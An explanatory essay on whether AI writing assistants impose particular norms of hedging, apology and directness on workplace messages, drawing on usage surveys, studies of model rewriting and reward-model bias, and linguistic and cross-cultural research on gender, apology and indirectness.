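# Whose Norms of Assertiveness and Emotional Display AI Assistants Teach at Work

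## What people ask assistants about speaking up and showing feeling at work

AI assistants are chat programs, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that answer questions and write text on request. Many people use them at work to word a request to a manager, decide whether to apologise, judge how much irritation to show in a reply, or decide how much money to ask for. *PersonaMail* (2026), a research project on email writing, used similar tasks. In one, a mid-level employee asks for a raise during a pay freeze and may mention another job opportunity, "but without sounding like you're issuing an ultimatum". Helping with such a message requires some idea of how a competent person talks and feels at work. Those ideas differ by culture, gender and class, so advice that looks neutral may reflect norms the asker doesn't share.

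*Assertiveness* means openly stating one's own wants, opinions or objections while respecting the other person's. A nurse who tells a colleague "I can't swap shifts this weekend", without attacking the colleague or inventing an excuse, is being assertive. A *hedge* is a word or phrase that softens a claim or request, such as "I think", "maybe" or "just". "I think the total may be off" is a hedged form of "The total is wrong". *Register* is the style of language that suits a situation. "Can u send the file" and "Could you please forward the document?" make the same request in different registers.

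A *display rule* is a learned social norm about which emotions a person may show, to whom, when and how strongly. A waiter who smiles at a rude customer and then swears in the kitchen is following one. Psychologists use *agentic* for traits of self-assertion and competence, and *communal* for traits of warmth and care for others. A manager who describes someone as "driven and decisive" in a reference letter is praising agentic traits, while one who writes "kind and supportive" is praising communal traits.

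Hedging and assertiveness are not simple opposites. "I think we need another week" contains a hedge and still puts the objection on the table.

### How common the requests are

The large usage studies have no category for questions about how to say something to a boss, so any figure has to come from related categories. The fullest source is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), in which OpenAI staff and academic economists used automated classification to sort a sample of conversations. Practical guidance, information-seeking and writing together made up nearly 80% of use. According to passages of the paper quoted in National Review, writing accounted for 40% of work-related messages in June 2025, and about two-thirds of all writing messages were requests to change text that the user supplied. Orland (2025), in *What do people actually use ChatGPT for?*, reports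 that "personal writing or communication" made up 8% of conversations.

That 8% presumably includes wedding speeches as well as emails to a manager, while a draft pasted in for polishing would probably count as editing. David Deming, an economist on the study, also warned the Harvard Gazette (2025) against reading too much into the word "writing", since most of it is summarising, critiquing, cutting and translating. The requests at issue here are therefore a minority of a minority. But ChatGPT users were sending 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so even one message in a thousand would be 18 million a week. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports more than a billion users and still lists guidance, writing and information-seeking as the leading uses.

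*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Claude's developer, Anthropic, examined about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026 and identified those in which people asked what they themselves should do. These made up roughly 6% of the total, and 26% of them concerned work and careers, or about 1.5% of all the conversations. That share includes questions such as whether to take a job, but excludes plain requests for a draft. An automated classifier sorted the conversations, and Claude's users are not a cross-section of the public.

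Pay is the only topic on which people have been surveyed directly. The Harris Poll and Ruth AI, a company that sells an AI career adviser for women, surveyed 2,131 US adults online in June 2026. According to Allwork.Space's *New Harris Poll And Ruth AI Study* (2026), one in three had used AI for advice about money at work, including raises and how to negotiate, and 45% had used it for career or work advice. HR Dive adds that more than half of Millennials had asked AI about pay, and that 47% of all adults (53% of men) would let AI negotiate for them. Ruth AI benefits from high figures, but the sample was nationally representative and the question about past use was plain. A year earlier, Fortune (2025) reported that 18% of employees got salary information from AI assistants, but the two questions differ too much to calculate a growth rate.

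The evidence on requests about tone consists only of anecdotes, most of them from women. Axios' *Women have always self-edited. Now they're using ChatGPT to do it* quotes several. Alice Chan, a marketing professional who moved from the UK to San Francisco and has heard there that she is too direct, pastes her messages into ChatGPT and asks how a reader might take them. Angela Tran, who works in public relations, runs emails through AI so as not to seem "too pushy". But when Susannah Shattuck, a head of product, asks Claude to revise a counteroffer to a vendor, the result is almost always tougher than her own version.

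In the Women's Agenda article *Women learnt not to apologise at work. AI is undoing it*, a workplace trainer complains that when women ask a chatbot to check that a clear email sounds professional, it adds a "just", an apology and some caveats. She offers no data. Her account of softened emails and Shattuck's account of tougher counteroffers can easily both be true, because writing to a colleague and bargaining with a vendor are different tasks, and the two women also gave the tool different instructions.

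### Answering, rewriting, suggesting

An assistant can pass on a norm by answering a question, writing or rewriting a message, or suggesting the next few words. These methods differ in how easily the user can notice the norm and reject it.

Someone who asks "Should I tell my boss I'm overloaded?" gets a recommendation, usually with reasons, and can argue with it. In Anthropic's sample, users pushed back in 21% of the conversations about relationships and in 15% on average across the other subjects.

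When an assistant rewrites a message, it doesn't explain its wording. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) includes a typical case in which a user wants an email "kindly asking" a manager for feedback on a dashboard and advice on whether and how to publish it. The model's draft does this, but it also opens by hoping the manager is well and closes by offering to make any adjustments before sharing. The user asked for kindness but not for that offer, and anyone who sends the draft has at least rehearsed the idea that a message to a manager should end by volunteering more work.

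In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how such rewriting changes the tone of emails. They built a game in which the player, a human resources officer, handles awkward situations by email, such as refusing a new engineer's request for a private office without spoiling the engineer's enthusiasm. A model scored more than 600 emails for formality and empathy on scales from 1 to 7, and human annotators agreed well with its scores. Emails written by models clustered at high scores on both scales, while those written by people varied much more. When a model rewrote a human email, its scores moved towards that cluster, and the emails that started furthest away moved the most.

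The rewrites also often did better in the game. People alone passed 23.5% of the time, compared with 48% for Qwen 3 and 54% for Kimi K2, and a human email rewritten by a model could beat both. But the judge was GPT-4o, itself a language model, so the pass rate measures how GPT-4o rates emails. The models the study names as writers, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are also well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

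Suggested words are the smallest intervention. A mail program shows "Sorry for the delay" in grey after the greeting, and the user can accept it with one keystroke. The user has not asked for advice or a rewrite, and may not notice that apologising was a choice.

### Where the norm comes from

*Default advice* is what a model recommends when the prompt doesn't indicate the user's culture, gender, class or workplace. Cues about the user can change the advice: a name, a job title, a dialect, a remark like "as the only woman on the team". Audits of salary advice test for this by varying the user's gender and comparing the recommended sums. The language of the conversation can also affect the advice, since Korean and English texts reflect different manners. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites a test of 16 models in English and Czech in which grammatical register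 varied with the model, the prompt and the language. These influences can conflict. When an employee in Osaka asks in English about a Japanese manager, the language favors English-speaking norms, but the mention of a Japanese manager favors Japanese ones.

The default has to come from training, and the first possible source is the enormous body of text that a model starts by learning to predict. *The Deontic Gap* (2026), a study of how models express obligation, describes that text as heavily weighted towards formal, edited prose and short of everyday informal language. The trainer in Women's Agenda similarly explains the added apologies by saying that models learnt from real emails and that professional emails have long been deferential. That is plausible, but the trainer gives no evidence for it.

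Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on comparisons between answers. In the best-known method, human raters choose the better of two replies, a second model (the *reward model*) learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. This stage narrows the assistant's style. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) describes its training data as curated for polished, structured replies that raters like.

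Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, followed the change stage by stage in ten families of open models. They wrote the same requests in standard, casual and formal English and in several dialects, and measured how far the replies shifted to match. A score of 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests did, and 0 means they don't differ at all. For casual English, one model with seven billion parameters scored 0.413 before this further training and 0.009 after the stage that uses comparisons. After that stage, it still scored 0.141 for formal English. Five commercial chatbots scored at most 0.053 on casual English. So users who write formally get some formality back, while those who write casually get standard prose. The experiment tested how assistants reply to their users, and did not test how they would word a user's email to a third person.

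Raters' preferences also affect hedging. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that raters tended to reject answers that expressed doubt, though they did not particularly favor expressions of certainty. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five newer reward models by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of correct answers. The models' accuracy at picking those answers fell by 22.6% on average.

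The Women's Agenda trainer does not describe the brisk, unhedged emails that this evidence might lead one to expect from assistants. The evidence and the trainer's account are compatible if a model separates doubt about a fact from softness towards a person, as people do. A chatbot's confident tone about history is not good evidence that it will advise confidence towards a manager.

A reward model's scores depend on its base model as well as on its raters. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked agentic words like "success" higher than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked communal words like "friends"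 higher. The difference remained when the preference data and training procedure were identical, and the researchers traced it to the base models. Two companies could therefore hire the same raters and still end up with assistants that favor different values.

These experiments show that further training makes register more uniform, that reward models give lower scores to hedged answers to factual questions, and that the base model biases the scoring of agentic and communal words. It is an inference that these effects together produce a particular style of career advice, because none of the experiments traces a piece of advice, such as "apologise first", back to the texts or raters it came from. It is also unclear whose taste the raters represent, because their judgments vary with culture, demographics, expertise and the instructions they receive, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement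 Learning* (2026).

### One message, three versions

Suppose a junior analyst has to tell a manager that Friday's deadline is unrealistic. The data will not be clean until Monday, and the report will take two days after that.

> **Blunt:** Friday isn't realistic. The data won't be clean until Monday. I need until Wednesday.

> **Hedged:** I think Friday might be a bit tight, as the data probably won't be clean until Monday. Would Wednesday maybe be possible?

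> **Apologetic:** I'm so sorry to raise this when you're busy. I'm afraid I can't manage Friday, because the data won't be clean until Monday. Sorry for the trouble. Could I have until Wednesday?

All three contain the same reason and the same new date. What follows about their effects is judgment, not measurement.

The blunt version is the hardest to misunderstand. A manager who skims messages between meetings, or who has asked the team to flag problems early, gets the necessary information in three short sentences. But a manager who expects juniors to ask rather than announce may hear "I need" as a challenge. The reaction also depends on who sends the message. Jennifer Borchardt, a consultant interviewed by Axios, says the same message can strike one reader as aggressive and another as assertive.

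The hedged version clearly leaves the decision to the manager, which suits a workplace where rank counts. It also protects the analyst if the data arrive early. But "a bit tight" can mean "difficult but possible". A manager who takes words at face value, or who reads English as a second language, may answer "do your best" and still expect the report on Friday. The analyst then misses a deadline after giving what they thought was clear warning.

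In the apologetic version, the analyst acknowledges that the delay inconveniences the manager. Some apology is probably right if the analyst had promised Friday or if the manager now has to explain the delay to a client. Leaving it out could also seem cold in an office where people routinely apologise for imposing. But the late data are not the analyst's fault, and a manager who treats an apology as an admission may remember the delay as the analyst's failure. A manager who likes brevity also has to read past two apologies to find the date.

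Suppose the analyst pastes the blunt version into a chatbot and asks for something "more professional". If the pattern that Nguyen and colleagues measured holds here, the new version will be more formal and attentive to the manager's feelings. That would help with the manager who cares about rank but hurt with the one who skims. The analyst did not mention which manager will read it, so unless the chatbot asks, it will write in its default style.

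## Hedges and tentative phrasing

The trainer in Women's Agenda has spent 20 years telling women to delete phrases such as "just wondering if" and "I might be wrong, but" from their emails. That advice assumes women hedge more than men and that hedging reduces their authority. The linguist Robin Lakoff made both ideas famous in *Language and Woman's Place* (1973).

Lakoff described a "women's language" that included hedges, disclaimers, intensifiers such as "so" and "really", and tag questions, which turn a statement into a request for agreement ("It's hot today, isn't it?"). She argued that women learn to play down their authority because they hold a subordinate position in society, and that men speak assertively because they hold the dominant one. She drew mostly on introspection and the speech of people she knew, and asked other researchers to test her claims.

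### From women's language to powerless speech

William O'Barr and Bowman Atkins studied Lakoff's features of "women's language" in North Carolina courtrooms. In *"Women's Language" or "Powerless Language"?* (1980), they reported that some female witnesses used few of these features and some male witnesses used many. Their use depended more on a witness's social standing and experience of courts than on gender, so O'Barr and Atkins proposed the name "powerless language".

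In an experiment that Bonnie Erickson, O'Barr and others published in 1978, students heard or read the same testimony in a powerful or a powerless style. They found the witness more credible in the powerful style, whether the witness was a man or a woman. The powerless version combined hedges with hesitations, intensifiers and very polite forms, so the experiment can't show whether cutting hedges such as "I think" would by itself make a speaker more credible.

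In *Women Are More Likely Than Men to Use Tentative Language, Aren't They?*, Leaper and Robnett (2011) pooled 29 studies of face-to-face conversation with 3,502 participants. Women used more tentative language than men, but the average difference was only 0.23 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman would be more tentative than a randomly chosen man about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. When they dropped the most extreme 10% of samples, the difference fell to 0.15. The difference was also 0.15 for hedges alone and 0.38 for intensifiers, though the gaps between the types of wording could be chance.

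The difference varied with the setting. It was 0.31 among undergraduates and 0.10 among other people, and 0.28 in laboratories and 0.09 elsewhere. These two comparisons largely overlap, because every study of undergraduates took place in a laboratory. The difference was also larger in conversations of more than ten minutes than in shorter ones (0.37 against 0.19), and larger in groups than in pairs (0.43 against 0.18), although the contrast between groups and pairs narrowly missed statistical significance. The results from outside the laboratory, where the difference was close to zero, are probably the most relevant to advice about work.

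Leaper and Robnett also tested Lakoff's explanation that women hedge because men hold more power. If that were right, the gap should be larger in mixed-gender conversations than in same-gender ones. It was 0.21 in mixed-gender conversations and 0.37 in same-gender ones, so if anything it was smaller. They concluded that tentative language reflects sensitivity to other people rather than a lack of assertiveness. The evidence for this is weak, because the same-gender figure comes from five samples totaling 209 people and its margin of error includes zero.

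*Sex Differences in Powerful/Powerless Language Use* (Grob and Allen, 1996), an earlier review of 30 studies, led to very different advice. It also found that men used more powerful language, and concluded that people therefore see men as more credible and that powerful language can be taught. That view fits the trainer's advice and Just Not Sorry, an email plug-in that flags softening words. So we can't tell from the size of the gender gap whether anyone should close it.

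According to UC Davis' *Women Are Sort of More Tentative Than Men, Aren't They?*, the communication researcher Nicholas Palomares found no gender difference in tentative language when he asked people to write emails on neutral topics, such as recommending a restaurant. He concluded that people become tentative when a topic makes them think about gender and doesn't fit their own. On this account, a man may hedge as much as a woman on some topics.

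### What a hedge can do for the speaker

Janet Holmes, a linguist in New Zealand, objected in the 1980s to counting hedges without asking what each one was for. "I think the total is 4,000" may express doubt, but "I think you've used the wrong total" may come from someone who is sure and wants to spare a colleague embarrassment. Tag questions also vary in purpose. "The meeting's at three, isn't it?" checks a fact, while "You ran that project, didn't you?" can bring a quiet colleague into the discussion. A simple count would have hidden the difference Holmes found in her recordings, where women used more of the tags that drew others in and men used more of those that expressed uncertainty.

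Hedges can make a speaker more persuasive. In *Gender, Language, and Influence* (1990), the psychologist Linda Carli played 120 people a recorded argument, read by a man or a woman in either a tentative or an assertive style. The tentative woman persuaded men more than the assertive woman did, but she persuaded women less. The man was equally persuasive in both styles. So when a woman asks an assistant to strengthen a message, the best wording may depend on the reader's gender, which is a problem a man doesn't have. This finding is about listeners in 1990, though, and may not hold unchanged in an office today.

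Alison Fragale's *The Power of Powerless Speech* (2006) suggests that the effect of tentative speech on status depends on the type of work. In her experiments, people gave more status to speakers who used powerful language when a job required little cooperation. When colleagues depended heavily on one another, people gave more status to speakers who used powerless language, whom they saw as more communal. So a hedge that weakens a sales pitch may help someone who is about to join a close-knit team.

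### When the request itself contains hedges

Users also hedge when they talk to assistants, and this can change the text they get back. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) used 427 real requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Of these, 200 asked for an email, 200 for a job application or cover letter, and 27 for a resignation letter.

GPT-4 rewrote each request in two ways. In one version it added hedges, tag questions, collective words such as "we" and "our", and expressive adjectives such as "lovely", and in the other it removed these features and made the request more direct. For example, a request for a cover letter for a British tourist visa opened with "Could you possibly help us out" in the hedged version and "Write a cover letter" in the direct one.

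Van Koevering and Field call the two styles women-associated and men-associated, but "hedged" and "direct" are safer names because the support for the gender labels is uneven. For the claim that women use tag questions about twice as often as men, they cite two studies of film dialogue, one of them about the Harley Quinn film *Birds of Prey*. Taylor's *Hedging but no “Feminine” Adjectives* found that women giving business-themed TED talks used more tag questions than men, but found no support for Lakoff's claim linking expressive adjectives to women.

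Human raters judged that 57 of 60 sampled rewrites preserved the original task, but the hedged requests were less realistic than the direct ones. Raters scored how closely requests resembled real ones on a scale from 1 to 5. Genuine requests averaged 4.37, direct versions 4.33, and hedged versions 3.35. Hedged requests for emails contained nine hedges on average, so some of the effect may come from a style that few people use.

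Both versions of each request then went to four models: GPT-4, Gemma 2 (27 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and Llama (3 billion). GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the others are small, so none is nearly as capable as the strongest assistants of December 2026.

The researchers measured complexity by answer length, average word length, variety of vocabulary and two standard readability formulas. For style, they measured politeness as the proportion of polite expressions, and formality by comparing noun-like words with verb-like words, because formal prose relies more on nouns. They also measured "clout", which was meant to capture confidence and authority, by comparing the number of confident words with the number of tentative ones.

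Hedged requests generally produced plainer text, with shorter words and easier sentences. The difference was small, and it was clearest in emails and job applications. When the researchers repeated the experiment with names added, GPT-4's emails for direct requests were about a third of a school grade harder to read than those for hedged requests, and their words averaged about a twentieth of a letter longer.

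The style results come from GPT-4 alone:

| GPT-4's text | Email, hedged request | Email, direct request | Job application, hedged request | Job application, direct request | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 60.2 | 63.1 | 66.0 | 67.7 | Yes |
| Politeness | 0.0114 | 0.0107 | 0.0044 | 0.0032 | No |
| Clout | 15.8 | 14.3 | 38.4 | 35.2 | No |
| Hedges | 1.52 | 1.01 | 1.06 | 0.85 | Yes |
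| Expressive adjectives | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.44 | Yes |

For assertiveness, the study's most important results are the null ones, which suggest that asking GPT-4 timidly for an email does not produce a noticeably timid email. Hedged requests contained between 7 and 60 times as much polite language as direct ones, yet GPT-4's drafts were about equally polite. Clout was slightly higher after hedged requests, though the difference was well within chance. Emails drafted from hedged requests did contain half a hedge more on average.

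Van Koevering and Field tested whether the plainer text simply echoed the request. The complexity of a request explained at most 34% of the variation in the answer's complexity, and its style explained at most about 8% of the variation in the answer's style. Hedges and other features that carried over into the answers explained only part of the difference in complexity, and only for a few measures.

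They conclude that mirroring can't explain the results. The first test supports that only weakly, because 200 emails about different subjects will vary for many reasons besides the wording of the request. The two sets of requests differed by 15 points in formality and the resulting emails by about three, which looks a lot like partial mirroring.

There is even less evidence that the models were guessing the user's gender. When the researchers told GPT-4 to sign off with a typical man's or woman's name, the name had no significant effect on any measure. They also trained simple classifiers on the Llama model's internal activity, which distinguished hedged requests from direct ones with 98.8% accuracy but identified the gender of the name with only 71.7% accuracy. The paper's abstract suggests names and wording share a mechanism, but its detailed analysis describes their representations as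 largely separate. The simpler reading is that the models react to the wording, regardless of who uses it.

Dobson (2026) overstated the findings in *When 'I think' costs you*, an article for Canadian HR Reporter. She used the subheading "Less sophisticated responses for women", but the experiment didn't compare women with men. She also wrote that hedged requests led to less sophisticated and less formal text "each time", while direct requests led to longer, more complex and more formal answers. But word counts differed significantly only for GPT-4's emails, and that difference disappeared in the repeat with names. For resignation letters, Gemma and Mistral showed no significant difference on any measure of complexity.

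The paper is partly to blame, because its abstract also describes the responses as shorter. Dobson does report that names made no difference and points out that anyone who writes cautiously could be affected. The word "sophisticated" is misleading in both the abstract and Dobson's account, because the study uses it to mean average word length, and many managers would prefer the email with shorter words.

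### What changes when an assistant rewrites a draft

A user who pastes in a finished draft has already chosen how firm to be, so a rewrite can override that choice. The closest large test of this used newer models but a different kind of text. In March 2026, van Nuenen gave 300 personal stories to OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (*Voice Under Revision*, 2026). Each model received every story three times, with instructions to improve it, to rewrite it, or to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone. Van Nuenen then compared the resulting 2,700 rewrites with the originals on 13 markers of style.

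When asked to improve the stories, all three models shifted each of the 13 markers in the same direction. Contractions fell by 31%. For example, one writer's "I can't stop crying" became "I cannot stop crying". First-person pronouns fell by 9%, words became 8.5% longer, and commas became 67% more common. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. The results were almost the same when the models were asked to rewrite the stories instead of improve them.

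The instruction to preserve the author's voice reduced the average shift by 32%, from 1.11 to 0.76 standard deviations, which is still close to what statisticians usually call large. It was better at preventing additions than removals. It roughly halved the increases in emotional words and word length, but reduced the loss of first-person pronouns by only 10–15%. Contractions were an exception, since on average they hardly changed under this instruction. Claude's rewritten stories became more alike under this instruction than under the plain request to improve them.

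People who ask for light editing may have the same problem. As van Nuenen notes, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that text became more formal and impersonal even when the prompt asked only for minimal edits or grammar fixes.

None of van Nuenen's 13 markers measures hedging. The drop in first-person pronouns could include some lost uses of "I think", but it could equally come from changes to sentences like "I walked home". The printed examples are mixed. GPT-5.4 kept "what I think" in a writer's statement that a break-up had ended on good terms. Gemini made a finance chief's career advice firmer by changing "try to go toward an area" to "I always advise seeking out".

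### Do assistants add "just" or take it out?

The trainer's softened emails and the head of product's tougher counteroffers are only anecdotes. A fairly simple test of whether assistants add or remove tentative phrasing would be to collect real work emails, ask several assistants to make them more professional, and count "just", "sorry" and "I think" before and after. Nobody appears to have published such a count.

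Nguyen and colleagues compared workplace emails before and after rewriting. They found that many of the human emails had the right message but the wrong tone, often because a frustrated player had become curt. But their scores for formality and empathy don't show whether a rewrite added an apology or a friendly greeting.

Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, counted softening and indirect expressions in emails that assistants wrote from scratch. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash draft 54 emails in which an employee asks a supervisor for a favor, disagrees with a plan or turns down work. With English prompts, the averages per 100 words were 6.6 for GPT-5.5, 8.0 for Gemini and 8.7 for Claude, and Japanese prompts raised all three. The score combines hedges, apologies,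 thanks, polite questions and stock phrases such as "I hope this email finds you well", so we can't tell from it how often the models wrote "just".

For each situation, Sakai and colleagues offered American employees the least softened of six drafts. The employees kept most of it, and their emails were, on average, within about half a softening expression per 100 words of what they had written without help. If the least softened drafts roughly match what Americans already write, a typical draft is probably softer than that, which gives the trainer some indirect support. But an assistant can be firm. GPT-5.5's least softened refusal contains no apology and says "I can't accept the proposal assignment at this time".

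How much a model hedges also depends on the instruction, even with the newest models. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers and counted the qualifications that had no basis in the original paragraph. When asked only to polish the text, no model added more of these than the papers' authors had used. When asked to make the text hold up under peer review, GPT-6-astra added them to almost every paragraph that analysed results, and retracted at least one of the authors' claims in about 40% of those paragraphs. Claude Opus 5.5 added almost none under the same instruction.

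Mentioning a reviewer's likely concerns had the strongest effect, and even Claude Opus 5.5 then added qualifications. Asking for scientific accuracy, without mentioning review, had much the same effect as asking for text that would survive review. AI reviewers gave higher scores to the rewrites that addressed a reviewer's concerns, but people in a small study found these rewrites harder to read and thought the authors sounded less certain. This shows that a current assistant still hedges heavily when the request invites it, even though reward models penalize "I'm not entirely sure."

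Something similar may happen with email. An assistant asked to "polish this" might leave a firm message firm, but fill it with caveats if asked to "make sure my manager can't object to this." This is a guess, because qualifying a scientific claim is different from deferring to a boss.

The best evidence that assistants sometimes hedge too little comes from medicine, where software now listens to consultations and drafts the clinical notes. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared these drafts with the final notes. Where clinicians replaced text, they removed 6,990 hedges and added 10,381. They introduced hedging into 4,803 sections that had none and removed it entirely from 3,135. About 84% of replaced sections contained no hedges before or after. In a clinical note, a hedge such as "possible pneumonia" shows the next doctor how certain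 the diagnosis is, so a clinician who adds one is correcting the record. A tool that deleted every hedge to sound confident would make the note worse.

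## Apology, indirectness and confrontation across cultures

Hedging weakens a claim, but apologizing does more, because the speaker expresses regret for having wronged or inconvenienced someone. An apology can repair a working relationship after a mistake, but it can also leave the speaker blamed for somebody else's mistake, as the apologetic version of the analyst's deadline email might.

How much an apology concedes depends on what it includes. The psychologists Karina Schumann and Michael Ross distinguish eight elements: remorse, acceptance of responsibility, admission of wrongdoing, acknowledgment of harm, a promise to behave better, a request for forgiveness, an offer of repair and an explanation. "Sorry for the delay" expresses remorse and little else. "I should have checked the figures, and I'll send a corrected version tonight" admits a fault and offers a repair without using the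 word "sorry". An assistant that adds "sorry for the delay" to a user's email is only adding a courtesy, but if it adds "I should have checked", it admits fault on the user's behalf.

### Why women apologise more often

People who tell women to stop apologising at work usually assume that women apologise where men in the same position would not. Schumann and Ross (2010), in *Why Women Apologize More Than Men*, tested this with a diary study at a Canadian university. Every evening for 12 days, 33 female and 33 male students listed up to three occasions when they had apologised or done something that might have deserved an apology. They also listed up to three occasions when someone else had apologised to them or might have owed them an apology.

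Language Log's *Offenses and apologies*, a linguistics blog post about the study, gives the totals as 217 apologies reported by the women and 158 by the men. But the women also reported committing more offences, 267 against 196, so both groups apologised for about 81% of the offences they noticed. The women's apologies contained no more of the eight elements than the men's. The women also reported more offences by other people (242 against 164), which is hard to explain if women are simply quicker to blame themselves.

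Schumann and Ross concluded that men have a higher threshold for what counts as an offence. Scientific American's *Women Apologize More Frequently Than Men Do* describes their follow-up, in which 120 people rated the severity of three offences on a seven-point scale. Women rated the offences as more severe than men did, and the ratings predicted whether people thought the offences deserved an apology. Schumann's thesis, *When and Why Women Apologize More than Men*, replicated the gender difference with hypothetical offences.

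Readers of the blog objected that the women might have met more people each day, or remembered more of what happened. In the follow-up, people judged imaginary offences as well as remembered ones, which answers part of this objection. Another reader pointed out that students' diaries may not reflect how people apologise to a boss, which is a bigger problem for applying the result to offices.

If the threshold explanation does carry over to work, then telling someone to apologise less means telling them to overlook more. That might be good advice, but the study can't show whether the women were taking trivial things too seriously or the men were missing real slights. When a user asks an assistant "Do I need to apologise for this?", the answer also depends on some threshold, and the user may never learn what it is.

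### Blame in the United States, regret in Japan

People also disagree about what an apology means. Maddux, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *Cultural Differences in the Function and Meaning of Apologies*, proposed that Americans understand an apology as a way of assigning blame and restoring personal credibility, while Japanese people understand it as a general expression of remorse. Consistent with this, Japanese respondents to their survey apologised more often than Americans, were readier to apologise for events they had played no part in, and were less inclined to equate an apology with personal blame.

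Maddux and colleagues also ran an experiment on repairing trust. An apology for a breach of integrity, such as knowingly doing something dishonest, restored more trust among Japanese participants than among Americans. The gap was smaller when the apology was for a lapse of competence. That makes sense if Americans hear an apology as a confession, because admitting dishonesty confirms a serious flaw in someone's character, whereas ignorance can be fixed.

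The difference also appears in emails asking for a favor. For *Cultural Differences Between Japan and the United States in Uses of "Apology"*, 152 people wrote such an email, and more of the Japanese writers included an apology while more of the Americans included thanks. "Sorry for the trouble" and "thanks so much for your help" can therefore serve the same purpose, and an assistant that replaces one with the other may be translating correctly.

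If a storm delays a shipment, a Japanese supplier may apologise, and an American customer may take this as an admission and ask for a discount. A Japanese customer may find it cold when an American supplier explains the storm without apologising. The stakes are higher in a formal dispute. Wagatsuma and Rosett's *The Implications of Apology* (1986) describes how Japanese and American views of a sincere apology differ, and notes that a court may treat an apology as an admission.

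Nationality doesn't fully explain people's attitudes to apology, though. *Cross-cultural differences in apology* compared 376 people in the United States, China and Korea. Participants' readiness to apologise differed by country, but in all three countries they felt more obliged to apologise to a stranger than to a friend.

### Face

Linguists usually explain such differences with the idea of *face*, the public self-image that people want others to uphold. The sociologist Erving Goffman introduced it to the study of conversation, and Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson built a theory of politeness on it. In their account, people want others to approve of them and not to impose on them. A request imposes on the listener, a disagreement withholds approval, and an apology damages the speaker's own image. Brown and Levinson called these *face-threatening acts*.

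They proposed that the weight of a threat is the sum of three things:

> W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and listener, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is how great an imposition the act counts as in that culture. The greater the threat, the more a speaker will soften the act, hint at it or avoid it. Nobody measures these in units, so the formula is a list of what to consider. When a user pastes in an email without any background, the request gives the assistant some idea of R, but it has to guess D and P.

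Brown and Levinson thought their politeness theory applied everywhere, with different values in different places. The linguist Sachiko Ide objected that Japanese speakers have to choose forms that mark rank even when they say something harmless, so much of Japanese politeness isn't a strategy for softening threats.

### "Be direct at work" is a local rule

An AI assistant that tells users to state their point plainly because it is "more professional" implies that people should be less indirect at work than elsewhere. Sanchez-Burks, Lee and colleagues (2003), in *Conversing Across Cultures*, argued that this is an American belief. They traced it to Calvinist settlers of the 17th and 18th centuries, who held that people should keep feelings and personal relationships out of their work. If they are right, we would expect Americans to be more literal at work than outside it, but not necessarily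 East Asians.

Their experiment included 55 white American, 59 Chinese and 47 South Korean MBA students with at least four years of work experience. They all read a short evaluation that named three strengths, said the other areas were "not as strong", and ended with "Good job!" An American in an earlier experiment had written it to convey very poor ratings, which averaged 3.14 out of 9. The students had to guess the ratings. Half believed the note came from a performance review, and half believed one friend was telling another about a personality test.

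The Americans took the kind words more literally at work, guessing an average of 6.24 for the performance review and 5.86 for the friend's test. The setting made no significant difference to the Chinese students (6.44 and 6.38) or the Koreans (6.00 and 6.26). But the Americans were not significantly less accurate than the East Asians in either setting, and every group's average guess was at least 2.7 points too high. Translating an American's phrases into Chinese and Korean may have removed some of the clues.

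The evidence for a gap between countries comes from questionnaires. In one, MBA students described how they communicated with a particular colleague or with someone they knew only outside work. Americans said they were less indirect at work than outside it, while Koreans said they were more indirect at work. Outside work, Americans and East Asians did not differ. In another study, of 82 white Americans and 137 East Asians studying business at an American university, the Americans scored 2.94 for indirectness at work and 3.72 outside it on a seven-point scale. The East Asians scored 3.74 and 3.61. Differences in how strongly people valued the group over the individual did not explain the pattern.

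In the last study, Sanchez-Burks and colleagues randomly assigned 151 bilingual employees of two American companies in Thailand to receive a questionnaire in either English or Thai. Those who answered in English said they were less indirect at work than outside it, while those who answered in Thai reported no difference. The language of the form therefore seems to have been enough to change how people described themselves. But 83% of the Thai forms came back and only 54% of the English ones, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

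People's reports of their own style may show what they think is proper rather than what they do, but they are still useful for studying norms. Apparently the Americans, unlike the East Asians, believed that people should be more direct at work than elsewhere.

Local norms of assertiveness can still affect who becomes a leader. *Why East Asians but Not South Asians Are Underrepresented in Leadership Positions in the United States*, by Jackson Lu, Richard Nisbett and Michael Morris (2020), combines nine studies with about 11,000 participants, including data on chief executives, surveys in large companies and elections of student leaders. East Asians were less likely than white Americans to reach leadership positions, but South Asians were more likely to. South Asians faced more prejudice than East Asians, and the two groups were equally motivated to lead, so neither prejudice alone nor motivation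 can explain the difference. East Asians were less assertive on average, which helped explain the gap between them and South Asians.

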